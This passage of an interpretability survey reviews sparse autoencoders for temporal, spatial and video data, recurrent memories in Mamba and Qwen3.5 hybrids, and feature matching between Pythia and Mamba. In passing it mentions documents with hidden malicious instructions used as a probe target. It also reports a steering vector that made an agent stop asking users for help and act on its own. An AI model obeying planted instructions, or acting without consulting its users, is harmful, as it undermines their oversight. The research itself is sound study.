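A language model that was not told which method had produced the atoms also rated SPATIAL-SAE's higher for all four types. Smoothing alone does not explain the gain, because applying the smoothness penalty at the same strength to a single undivided code gave a concept match about 6 points lower than with two parts.

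The loss in reconstruction is largest in fine detail. The ordinary SAE explains a larger share of the variance, and its lead grows from 0.11 for the coarsest spatial patterns to 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are mostly not found in fine detail, although thin objects and the edges of large ones are.

The gain in concept match also depends on accepting worse reconstruction. An ordinary TopK SAE with 8 active atoms explains 61.1% of the variance and has a concept match of 58.0%. SPATIAL-SAE explains as much variance with 64 active atoms, and its match is 61.0%. When both explain around 70% of the variance, the ordinary SAE scores 57.5% with 16 atoms and SPATIAL-SAE scores 57.3% with 256. The spatial prior therefore gives cleaner atoms if a rough reconstruction is acceptable, but it has not produced a dictionary that is better in every respect.

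### Time in language models

Lubana and colleagues tested the independence assumption on text, using activations from two language models. Activations varied in more and more directions at later positions, which suggests that later tokens need more concepts to describe them. In artificial data with no such change over time, the number of directions stayed nearly constant. Combinations of the previous 500 activations also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

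Part of that 80% would appear even if neighbouring positions were unrelated. Any 500 independent directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% of a vector that varied equally in all directions. 500 activations from unrelated text would account for more, because a network's activations tend to vary mainly along the same directions.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter control. They joined sentences from different documents, so that each sentence stayed intact but was unrelated to its neighbours. This is the text equivalent of choosing random patches from an image. After an atom of an ordinary SAE had been active, later activations stayed aligned with it for longer in natural documents than in the spliced ones. Adding in the atoms' earlier weights also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but only when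 those weights came from the same document.

The growing number of directions is a problem for an SAE with a fixed limit on active atoms. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the number of directions in which activations vary around a point equals or exceeds this limit, an accurate SAE must give different codes to some nearly identical points. A gradual change in the network can then look like a sudden switch from one set of atoms to another.

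Several methods try to build persistence into the dictionary. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the atoms for slowly changing content and reward them for having similar weights on adjacent tokens. Probes on the resulting codes identified the subject of a text better than probes on ordinary SAEs, with little or no loss on parts of speech. *Beyond Token Scale* objects that such a dictionary still learns to reproduce individual tokens, and proposes SAEs for longer chunks of text. (*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes the same complaint about BatchTopK SAEs.)

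Lubana and colleagues instead use an attention layer to predict part of each activation from the earlier ones and fit an ordinary SAE to the rest. The design resembles SPATIAL-SAE, but uses earlier tokens in place of surrounding patches. Their method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. In 50 invented stories, the predicted codes were much more alike within an event than across events, whereas ordinary SAE codes tended to group tokens by word. Some of the similarity within events comes from the method itself, since a code computed from shared context will change slowly whatever the network represents.

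An editing experiment is more informative. The researchers gave the model a long list of words produced by a random walk between nine linked words. The model learns from this list which words can follow which. They then replaced the representation of the current word with that of another. Edits using the predicted codes changed the model's next guess as the links implied for four of the nine words, while edits using the other codes did not work.

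Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each atom should persist. Their SAE reconstructs each activation from a running memory $m_j$ of each atom's weight $z_j$:

$$m_j^{(t)}=\rho_j\,m_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\rho_j)\,z_j^{(t)}$$

An atom with $\rho_j=0.5$ loses half its memory at every token, while one with $\rho_j=0.99$ takes about 69 tokens to lose half. Training gave most atoms short memories and a few atoms long ones. A probe on the slowest-decaying atoms identified a passage's subject nearly as well as a probe on atoms selected using the subject labels. When a document contained a hidden malicious instruction, the slow atoms also kept a usable trace of it for longer than the fast ones did, in tests of up to 350 tokens.

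Independence therefore seems a fair approximation for most atoms, but not for the minority that follow the topic. Ignoring time also does little harm to reconstruction, since the new SAE and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE both explained 73% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B. Depth may also matter, because Lubana and colleagues found that the part predicted from context no longer dominated in a layer about four fifths of the way through a Llama model. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such late layers better.

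### Video

Each patch in a video has neighbours in both space and time. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) ran DINOv2 on clips of people handling objects and trained TopK SAEs on the patch activations. The average correlation from one frame to the next was 0.435 for the raw activations but only 0.277 for the SAE's codes. An atom for a hand pushing an object could be active in one frame, inactive in the next and active again later.

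They attribute the drop to the hard selection of the top $k$ atoms, since a tiny change in the image can move an atom above or below the cut-off. If a normally distributed signal has a correlation of 0.435 between frames, recording only whether it is above or below its average reduces the correlation to 0.29. Thresholding alone can therefore cause a drop of this size, even when the atoms point in the right directions.

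Rewarding the SAE for using similar codes at the same place in consecutive frames, and reserving a fifth of the atoms for broad content, raised the correlation to as much as 0.462, but the variance explained fell from 45% to 28%. For VideoMAE, a network trained on video, the reward for similar codes made little difference to how well atoms predicted the action. The reward also helped less on clips with more camera movement, probably because the same place in two frames then often shows different things.

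### The hypothesis or the training objective?

The independence assumption fails in images, text and video, and nothing in the derivation of the prior is specific to images or text. In the video experiment, DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the correlation between frames must come from the clips rather than from connections inside the network. The assumption therefore fails for structured data in general, and should also fail for audio recordings and sensor readings. It should hold when each activation summarises a separate, unrelated item, as in the dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained on models that produce one vector per text.

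The dependencies between positions vary with the data. A token in these language models depends on earlier tokens, while an image patch depends on the patches all around it. On a chessboard, a bishop can connect squares at opposite corners, so a penalty that made adjacent squares agree would impose the wrong structure.

None of this refutes the linear representation hypothesis, because the assumption that fails comes from the training objective and is not one of the hypothesis's three conditions. Mencattini and colleagues keep all three and add a fourth condition about neighbouring positions.

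The sparsity condition is a partial exception. If features accumulate as a text goes on, no single $k$ will suit both the first token and the thousandth. The hypothesis can still hold if the number of active features stays small compared with the dictionary, but whether it does is still unclear. Lubana and colleagues show that context explains much of an activation, but their predicted codes have no limit on the number of active atoms, so the result doesn't show that a few atoms are enough to describe that context.

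## What should be decomposed in recurrent and hybrid models?

A language model's architecture determines where it keeps information from earlier tokens. A transformer's attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for every earlier position. This store grows with the text, and later tokens can look up each position separately. A state space model instead adds information from every position to a state of fixed size. A dictionary for such a model could describe the residual stream, the state, or what a single token adds to the state.

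### How a token changes the state

In S4, the state space model from which Mamba developed, each channel of a layer has its own small state, which the other channels do not affect (*Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* (2026) describes this layout). Mamba keeps the layout. Take one channel, whose input at token $t$ is a single number $x_t$ and whose state $s_t$ is a short vector:

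$$s_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,s_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\cdot s_t$$

$A$ is a diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries, so the first term shrinks each entry of the old state. The second term adds the new input along the vector $B_t$, and $C_t$ maps the state to the channel's output $y_t$. Mamba computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the step size $\Delta_t$ from the current token, whereas S4 uses the same values for every token. A larger $\Delta_t$ shrinks the old state more and gives the new input more weight.

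All channels share $B_t$, so if their states form the rows of a matrix, each token adds an outer product to that matrix. The outer product $ab^\top$ of two vectors is the matrix with entry $a_i b_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$.

Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, has an explicit matrix $S_t$ in each of its heads:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

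The layer uses the current token to compute a key $k_t$ of length one, a value $v_t$, a query $q_t$ and two numbers between 0 and 1, $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_t$. It first erases a fraction $\beta_t$ of what the memory holds under $k_t$. It then multiplies what remains by the forget gate $\alpha_t$ and writes the new value under $k_t$. The layer then reads the memory using the query, giving the most weight to values whose keys are most similar to the query.

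### Two tokens in a 2-by-2 memory

Suppose the memory starts empty and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ equal 1. The first token has the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(2,1)$, and the second has the key $(0,1)$ and the value $(1,3)$. Their writes add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1,0)$ returns $(2,1)$, and the query $(0,1)$ returns $(1,3)$. A third token with the key $(1,0)$ and the value $(5,5)$ replaces the top row and leaves the bottom row unchanged.

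In a two-dimensional residual stream, a layer adds a vector such as $(2,1)$, which an atom with two numbers can represent. The same atom can't represent a write to the memory, because $(2,1)$ does not specify a key. The key $(1,0)$ would place $(2,1)$ in the top row of the memory, and the key $(0,1)$ would place it in the bottom row.

Flattening the matrix into a list of four numbers gives the atoms the right size but doesn't require them to be outer products, as each token's write is. An SAE could reconstruct the final memory perfectly with the single atom $(2,1,1,3)$, which combines both tokens. If a researcher replaced the second write with this atom, the query $(1,0)$ would return $(4,2)$ instead of $(2,1)$. No single token could have written this atom, because the two diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 outer product have the same product as the other two, and here the products are 6 and 1.

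### Dictionaries for the residual stream of hybrids

Hybrids also have a residual stream, where ordinary atoms fit. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained TopK SAEs after every layer of seven models, including four Qwen3.5 hybrids with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The SAEs used 50 or 100 active atoms, and almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead atoms, meaning atoms that never activate. SAE training therefore works on these hybrids, but having few dead atoms does not show that the live ones match features. The team's two steering case studies used Qwen3 models, which have attention in every layer, rather than the hybrids.

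According to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, while SAE collections for Llama and Gemma also cover the outputs of attention and feedforward layers. Qwen-Scope has no dictionary for the recurrent memory. There seem to be no published dictionaries for Jamba or Zamba, two earlier families that combine Mamba layers with attention.

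*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tested whether a hybrid model's atoms can help steer it. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, repeats a block of three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and one attention layer. Yap trained nine SAEs on the residual stream, some after recurrent layers and some after attention layers. Yap then trained linear probes to predict each of five traits, such as autonomy, from the atoms' weights. The steering vector for a trait was the sum of the atoms' directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe.

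The model then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help. With the autonomy vector, this fell to 5%, and the average number of other calls rose from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. Vectors for tool use and deference also worked, but those for persistence and risk did not. The risk probe predicted its trait about as well as the tool-use probe from the same SAE, so risk is another direction that was readable but did not steer the network. Yap did not compare the vectors with a simple difference between average activations, so it is unclear whether the SAE helped.

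The successful vectors came from both recurrent and attention layers, which suggests that steering works at either kind of layer. This result provides little information about the recurrent memory, because the residual stream after a Gated DeltaNet layer also contains the output of every earlier layer.

Adding the autonomy vector only while the model was generating text had no detectable effect, so Yap infers that the model decides how to act while reading the prompt and carries the decision forward in its recurrent state. But the keys and values that the attention layers store from the prompt could carry the decision instead. Restoring one of the two memories to its unsteered contents before generation starts would test which one carries it. Steering throughout also had a larger effect than steering only the prompt (1.01 standard deviations compared with 0.61), so steering during generation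 may still matter once the prompt has been steered.

An untrained network is a useful baseline for recurrent models too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of stock data and fitted TopK SAEs to each layer's hidden states. In an early version of the study, the atoms identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score, but the network had received inputs that helped define those labels and had been trained on the labels themselves. Without those inputs or that training, the score fell to 0.398, compared with 0.364 for an untrained Mamba and 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs. The network may never have learned to represent the type of market, so this result doesn't show that SAEs fail on Mamba.

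### Replacing a single write

Young built a dictionary for the recurrent memory itself. Each atom in WriteSAE is a rank-1 matrix, the outer product $p_i u_i^\top$, where $p_i$ takes the place of a key and $u_i$ the place of a value. For one head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, an atom needs 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an atom on the flattened memory. Young trained 2,048 atoms per head on memories from 5,000 web passages, with 32 atoms active at a time.

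The SAE learns to reconstruct the whole memory, minus its average. The main test is whether one of its atoms can replace the write of a single token:

1. At a given position, find the atom with the largest weight $z_i$.
2. Remove the token's own write, $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$, and add $z_i\,p_i u_i^\top$ in its place.
3. Run the rest of the network and measure how far the probabilities for the next token have moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed.
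4. Repeat the test with the write deleted, and again with a random outer product given the same weight.

The table shows the median KL divergence for one head in each layer.

| Model and layer | Atom | Write deleted | Random | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
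| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Qwen layers, atoms beat deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The average over the 15 usable heads in layer 9 was 89.3%, so the result does not depend on choosing a favorable head.

### Is beating deletion enough?

An atom can beat deletion while restoring very little of the original write. Let the write have length one, and let the replacement have length $c$ and a cosine similarity of $\rho$ to it. The squared error in the memory is then

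$$1 - 2c\rho + c^2$$

Deletion gives a squared error of 1, so the replacement is better whenever $c$ is positive and below $2\rho$. In layer 9, the better-aligned group of atoms had a typical similarity of 0.26 to the writes they replaced. Even at the best possible length, an atom with that similarity removes only 7% of the squared error. A random outer product is nearly orthogonal to the write, so its error is about $1 + c^2$, which is usually worse than deletion. Beating either deletion or a random outer product is therefore not a demanding test.

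Deletion is also an unusually damaging edit in Gated DeltaNet, because the layer still erases part of what it had stored under the token's key but writes nothing new in its place.

The success rate hides large differences in how well the atoms work. The rate is highest in layer 1, where using the atom instead of deleting the write lowers the median divergence by only 27%, compared with 63% in layer 9. With the atom in place, the model's most probable next token still typically changed at about 40% of the positions where an atom was active, compared with 63% to 70% after deletion.

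Similarity to the original write also did not predict which atoms worked. Atoms with a median similarity below zero still beat deletion at 91.5% of positions. Such an atom typically moves the memory further from its original contents than deletion does, yet it brings the output closer. Perhaps many different writes would help about equally. Testing this would require stronger baselines, such as the head's average write or another live atom chosen at random.

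Young tested one strong alternative to WriteSAE. An ordinary SAE reconstructed the flattened memory, and singular value decomposition then found the single outer product closest to that reconstruction. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, this alternative beat deletion at 91.4% of positions and WriteSAE beat it at 91.3%, so atoms with a special shape were unnecessary there. They helped on Mamba-2, where WriteSAE beat deletion at 82.9% of positions and the alternative at 76.3%.

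### From a write to the output

The recurrence makes it possible to estimate how an extra write will affect later predictions. Suppose a researcher adds $\varepsilon\,p_i u_i^\top$ to the memory at position $t_0$. The forget gates shrink it at each later token, and the query at position $t$ then reads it. The score of a possible next token $y$, before the softmax, changes by about

$$\Delta \ell_y \approx \varepsilon\,G\,(p_i\cdot q_t)\,(u_i\cdot g_y), \qquad G=\alpha_{t_0+1}\,\alpha_{t_0+2}\cdots\alpha_t$$

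Here $g_y$ is the token's output vector, mapped into the head's 128 dimensions. If every forget gate equals 0.9, about 35% of the write remains after ten tokens. The formula assumes that later keys barely overlap with $p_i$, since an overlapping key would erase part of the write. It also leaves out most of what later layers do.

In the head that Young studied most closely, the formula explained 98% of the variance in the measured changes. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but the appendix describes fitting $G$ separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. The 98% therefore probably overstates how much the gates alone predict. In a separate test, Young used the formula to choose a write that should raise a given token's score. The score rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes of the change correlated at only 0.16.

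Larger edits could change the model's output text. Young took tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote the chosen direction at three positions, at three times the normal strength. The share of these tokens that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33% to 100%. Tokens that started much further down the ranking never appeared. The experiment supports the formula but not the dictionary, because the direction came from the network's output weights rather than a learned atom.

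An edit that did use atoms had mixed results. In Qwen3.5-4B, strengthening atoms that were active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks by a third. In another layer, applying the same procedure to atoms that were somewhat more active on proper nouns had no effect on capitalised words.

### Where the method fails

Only 316 of the 2,048 atoms in the main Qwen3.5-0.8B dictionary were ever active on held-out text. When Young switched from BatchTopK to JumpReLU, nearly all the atoms became active, but an average of 1,142 were active at once, which is more than half the dictionary and too many for a sparse code. A stronger sparsity penalty might have produced one, so these two results do not show whether the memory is a sparse sum of writes.

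The atoms also changed with the random seed, although the number that resembled real writes was fairly stable. Fewer than 1% of the atoms had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in another run. This threshold is stricter than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for ordinary SAEs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Replacement failed in the one head of Qwen3.5-4B that Young tested. Atoms beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions, no better than chance, even though this SAE reconstructed the memory more accurately than the smaller model's SAE. Young states in an appendix that the success rate stays above 89% across the Qwen models, which contradicts this result. Replacement also failed in RWKV-7 (45%) and DeltaNet (48%), a relative of Gated DeltaNet without the forget gate.

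A likely cause is that the SAE is trained to reconstruct everything that has accumulated in the memory, while the test requires the contribution of one token. This mismatch should be largest in DeltaNet, where nothing fades over time. A few DeltaNet atoms had a similarity of 0.997 to the original writes. By the error formula above, an atom that well aligned moves the memory further from its original contents than deletion does only if it is about twice as long as the write, which could easily happen when its weight reflects many earlier tokens. Training on the individual writes would avoid the problem, and Young suggests a loss that takes them into account.

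Alignment was also weaker in the larger models. The typical similarity between the better-aligned atoms and the original writes was 0.26 in the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.15 at 4 billion and 0.09 at 27 billion. Each figure comes from a single head, and the heads were at different depths, so model size may not explain the decline.

Similarity was lower in RWKV-7 (0.18) and lowest in Mamba-2 (0.06). Young attributes these differences to the form of the write, with Gated DeltaNet writing an outer product and Mamba-2 making a diagonal update. But in the usual equations for Mamba-2, the write is also an outer product, and "diagonal" describes how the old state decays. The form of the write therefore can't explain the gap between Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. The formula for the output also failed on Mamba-2 and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it did worse than always predicting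 the average change. On Mamba-2, 3,600 attempts to promote a chosen token had no effect.

### Does limited capacity cause superposition?

A state of fixed size can't keep everything from a long text separate. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each key has 128 numbers, so a head can hold at most 128 values under keys at right angles to each other. In the 2-by-2 example, the limit is two. If a third token writes $(1,1)$ under the key $(0.6,0.8)$ and the layer erases nothing, the query $(1,0)$ returns $(2.6,1.6)$ instead of $(2,1)$.

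Older theory also links a recurrent network's memory to its size. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* calculates that the capacity of linear recurrent networks grows in proportion to the number of units. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyzes memories that store items as a sum of random codes and retrieve each one by similarity, with some loss. Recurrent networks that learned their own codes did no better than existing schemes of this kind.

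However, a network with too little room can also forget. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied when it overlaps features instead. They ran the delayed-repetition experiments that Shi and colleagues describe. In a linear recurrent network with the recurrent matrix $W$ and the input direction $w$, the state is

$$h_t = w\,x_t + Ww\,x_{t-1} + W^2w\,x_{t-2} + \dots$$

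The same input thus has a different direction depending on how many steps ago it arrived. Repeating $d$ features after a delay of $\tau$ steps requires $d(\tau+1)$ directions. If the state has fewer dimensions, some directions must overlap or the model must drop some features.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. An input of the wrong age may lie partly along the direction the network is reading, or several stored inputs may add up to resemble another input. A fully linear network reduces both errors by letting inputs fade as they age, so that the vectors representing them spiral towards zero.

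A ReLU at the output changes the best strategy because, as in the toy model of superposition, it removes interference from stored inputs that point away from the readout direction. When inputs are rare, the network stores them in these directions and rotates each one into the readout direction when it is due. The directions spread over about 270 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees when inputs are frequent. If the recurrence also contains a ReLU, the network can discard an old input at once instead of letting it fade.

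Limited capacity therefore leads to superposition in these models only when they are nonlinear and their inputs are rare. Most of the experiments used states with only two numbers, but the best networks with 100 units used the same strategy to hold 75 features over a delay of two steps, which requires 225 directions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that rarity over time may be a strong assumption. Language modeling also rarely requires repeating an input after a fixed delay.

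Current recurrent language models also can't use this strategy in the same form. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a positive number, which can shrink the entry but not change its sign, so a stored input cannot rotate from the harmless side to the readout direction. Mamba-3 adds complex-valued states, which can rotate. In Gated DeltaNet, the forget gate shrinks a write without rotating it. The value part always keeps its direction, and the key part rotates only when a later key overlaps with it. The age of a write may therefore show mainly in its size, as in the small GRUs that stored order by magnitude. A dictionary for such a memory might not need a separate atom for each age, but anyone interpreting it would have to treat the atoms' weights as informative.

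Measurements of real states do not yet show that capacity is the limiting factor. In Young's sample, the memory of a Gated DeltaNet head varied along only about 70 effective directions out of 16,384. This suggests unused capacity, but variance can be a poor measure of how much is used, because low-variance components may still carry information needed to process later tokens.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports a form of superposition specific to Mamba. But its SAE for Mamba had 12,288 atoms and its SAE for Pythia had 32,768, a difference the paper acknowledges as a confound. Both SAEs decomposed the residual stream, so they could not show whether features overlap in the recurrent state.

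The task also matters. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature count means little unless we also know what the network has to do with each feature. A hybrid's recurrent layers may need to store less information than Mamba's, since its attention layers can look up earlier tokens directly. If so, a hybrid should have less superposition in its recurrent state than a purely recurrent model of the same size trained on the same text.

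## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Mamba and transformers store earlier text differently, but researchers can train ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of both and check whether the atoms correspond. If they do, much of what people have learned about features in transformers should carry over to Mamba.

### Matching atoms by their activity

Two dictionaries list their atoms in unrelated orders, so comparing them requires matching their atoms first. Comparing directions does not work, because separately trained models have no reason to use the same direction for the same feature. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with transformers that share an architecture but have different random initializations. One model's dictionary fitted the other's activations poorly until it was rotated, after which it scored 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia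 models. A rotation preserves angles, so if directions are nearly orthogonal in one of these models, they are in the other too. The general linear maps in Roeder and colleagues' theorem do not guarantee this.

The activity of atoms is easier to compare. If two models split text into the same tokens, a researcher can run both on the same text and record how strongly each atom responds to each token. Two atoms match if their responses rise and fall together.

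In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched atoms this way and then tested whether the matched atoms were arranged alike. In the middle layers of several pairs of transformers, the arrangements were more similar than under random pairings. The result is not circular, because they matched atoms by activity and compared their arrangements by direction. However, they dropped atoms that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and kept only pairs that shared a word among the tokens that activated them most strongly. The result therefore applies only to the atoms that were easiest to match, and only in transformers.

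### Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both have a residual stream with 768 dimensions, split text in the same way and learned from the same collection of text. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 atoms after every layer, which gave 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran both models on a million tokens. If $v_i$ is the record of Pythia's atom $i$ and $u_j$ that of Mamba's atom $j$, the score of atom $i$ is its best correlation with any atom in any layer of Mamba:

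$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}(v_i,u_j)$$

Suppose two atoms are either on or off, and each is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If a share $q$ of one atom's active tokens also activate the other, their correlation is $(q-p)/(1-p)$. When both atoms are rare, this is almost equal to $q$, so a correlation of 0.7 means that they share about 70% of their active tokens.

The highest of 590,000 correlations will be above zero by chance alone, so Wang and colleagues also matched Pythia's atoms to those of a random SAE with the same number of atoms and sparsity as Mamba's. These matches scored below 0.2 on average. They also added two comparisons to estimate how high a score could realistically be, since even two SAEs trained on the same model differ.

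| Pythia's atoms compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a second Pythia | SAE training, the model's random seed and data order | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | All of these and the architecture | 0.681 |

Each row adds a source of difference to the row above it, so the drop between rows estimates the effect of that source. Retraining only the SAE leaves the score 0.194 short of a perfect match. Retraining the model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.044. The randomness of SAE training therefore accounts for more of the mismatch than the change from attention to a recurrent state.

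These differences are only rough estimates, because correlations are not additive. The search through Mamba also covers twice as many atoms as the search through the second Pythia, which gives Mamba a small advantage. If chance correlations are normally distributed, the expected maximum over $M$ candidates grows with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, so doubling $M$ from 295,000 to 590,000 raises it by less than 3%.

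Architecture affects some atoms more than others. More than 60% of Pythia's atoms matched Mamba about as well as they matched the second Pythia, with scores less than 0.05 apart. But the middle 90% of the differences ran from −0.23 to 0.07, so a minority matched Mamba much less well.

An earlier version of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), gave averages of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.81 for the same three comparisons, using a different sample of text. The order is the same, but the estimated effect of architecture rose from 0.02 to 0.044 in the published version. The earlier version also found almost no match between individual neurons, whereas the published version found a weak match, with a score of 0.291 compared with 0.078 by chance.

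The 2024 version repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M and found slightly lower scores than for Mamba. Wang and colleagues do not conclude from this that RWKV is less like a transformer, because its SAEs may have trained less well. The published version adds checks on models with 2.8 billion parameters and on TopK SAEs. They say these checks support the same conclusion.

Matched atoms also tend to lie at the same relative depth. For example, the match for an atom in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 is most likely near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Early layers are a partial exception, since Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two.

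### Simple features match best

Nearly all atoms with a correlation close to 1 were simple, responding to one token such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Most of the more complex atoms had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models had an atom for the phrase "more or less", and the two correlated at 0.83. The best match for an atom for certain kinds of books and treatises was an atom for long words connected with books, videos and events, with a correlation of 0.36. Most atoms with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

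Wang and colleagues confirmed the trend by having GPT-4o rate each atom's complexity from the ten examples that activate it most strongly. They point out that two atoms with a low correlation may still respond to the same theme, but most strongly on different examples.

The trend weakens the case for shared learned features. Both models receive the same tokens, and Heap and colleagues found that even a dictionary for an untrained transformer consists largely of single-token atoms. Two such atoms for the same comma would correlate almost perfectly even if neither model had learned anything. The random SAE does not control for this, because its atoms do not respond consistently to tokens.

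Comparing Mamba with the second Pythia does not remove the problem either. A comma atom scores close to 1 in both comparisons, so the difference between its scores is close to zero, and it counts as a feature that survives the change of architecture. In a dictionary full of such atoms, the average difference would be small, making architecture look unimportant. The difference for complex atoms alone would be more informative than the difference for all atoms.

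Correlations also fell from Pythia's early layers to its late ones, so agreement was best near the input, where shared tokens matter most. If the match came mainly from the shared goal of predicting the next token, we would expect good agreement near the output, where Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies. But late features are also more complex, and complex features may score lower for reasons unrelated to depth.

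### An alignment of 99.98%

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports much stronger agreement. It matches atoms from the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, and counts 99.98% of Mamba's atoms as aligned. It measures alignment by Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that activate both atoms divided by the number that activate at least one. An atom counts as active on a token if it has any weight above zero.

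The best overlaps all lay between 0.234 and 0.411. An overlap of 1 would mean that two atoms are active on exactly the same tokens, and no atom came close to that. The paper's threshold for alignment, 0.35, falls inside this narrow range and was chosen after looking at the same data. At a threshold of 0.42, none of the atoms would count as aligned.

Whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the atoms are active. Suppose a Mamba atom is active on 38% of tokens and some Pythia atom is active on every token. They are both active on 38% of tokens and at least one is active on 100%, so the overlap is

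$$J=\frac{0.38}{1}=0.38$$

This pair would count as aligned, although the Pythia atom carries no information about when the Mamba atom is active. Two unrelated atoms can also pass without either being always on. If each is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently of the other, their expected overlap is

$$J=\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

This is 0.38 for $p=0.55$ but 0.005 for $p=0.01$, so an overlap of 0.35 between two rare atoms would be good evidence of a match.

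The paper doesn't report activity rates or the average number of active atoms per token, so readers cannot tell which case applies. If Mamba's atoms were typically active on 38% of tokens, about 4,700 of the 12,288 would be active at once, and the dictionary would not be sparse. Some of the atoms the paper describes seem to be active much less often, such as one for the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles. But descriptions based on an atom's strongest responses can miss weak activity elsewhere, which this measure counts the same as strong activity.

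The narrow range is also suspicious. Wang and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 for more than a quarter of Pythia's atoms. For rare atoms that are either on or off, a correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.9. Two working dictionaries for such similar models should contain at least some pairs that overlap this much, such as an atom in each for the same punctuation mark.

The paper suggests that future work compare the scores with those of random pairs. That would be too lenient, because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes a better null model for comparing the layers of two networks. It shuffles which inputs correspond and then repeats the whole search for the best match. The same method could be used for atoms, and it would preserve how often each one is active. A match with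 an atom that is always active would score 0.38 both before and after the shuffle, which would show that the match is meaningless.

### The same circuit, one token late

Models can also be compared by how they carry out a task. In an induction task, a text contains a pair of tokens, such as "Harry Potter", and later repeats the first one. The model should predict the second. Many transformers do this with two attention heads:

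1. At "Potter", the first head looks back one position and records that the previous token was "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", the other head looks for a position whose previous token was "Harry". It finds "Potter" and raises that token's score.

Mamba has no attention heads. To find out how it solves the task, Wang and colleagues replaced some of its internal values with those from a text whose second token was different, and measured how much the correct answer's score fell. Replacing the recurrent state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two occurrences were 8 or 128 tokens apart. No other layer had nearly as large an effect.

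They then replaced the input to this state one position at a time. Replacing it at "Potter" had almost no effect, but replacing it at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. The cause is a short convolution in each Mamba layer, which mixes the current token with the three before it. In layer 17, it combines "Harry" and "Potter" one position after "Potter", where the layer writes the combination into its state. When "Harry" comes up again, the model uses it to retrieve "Potter".

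Both models store each token together with the one before it, then use the earlier token to look up the later one. Wang and colleagues call Mamba's delay the off-by-one motif. The architecture doesn't require this delay, since the convolution can also use the current token and could write "Potter" immediately.

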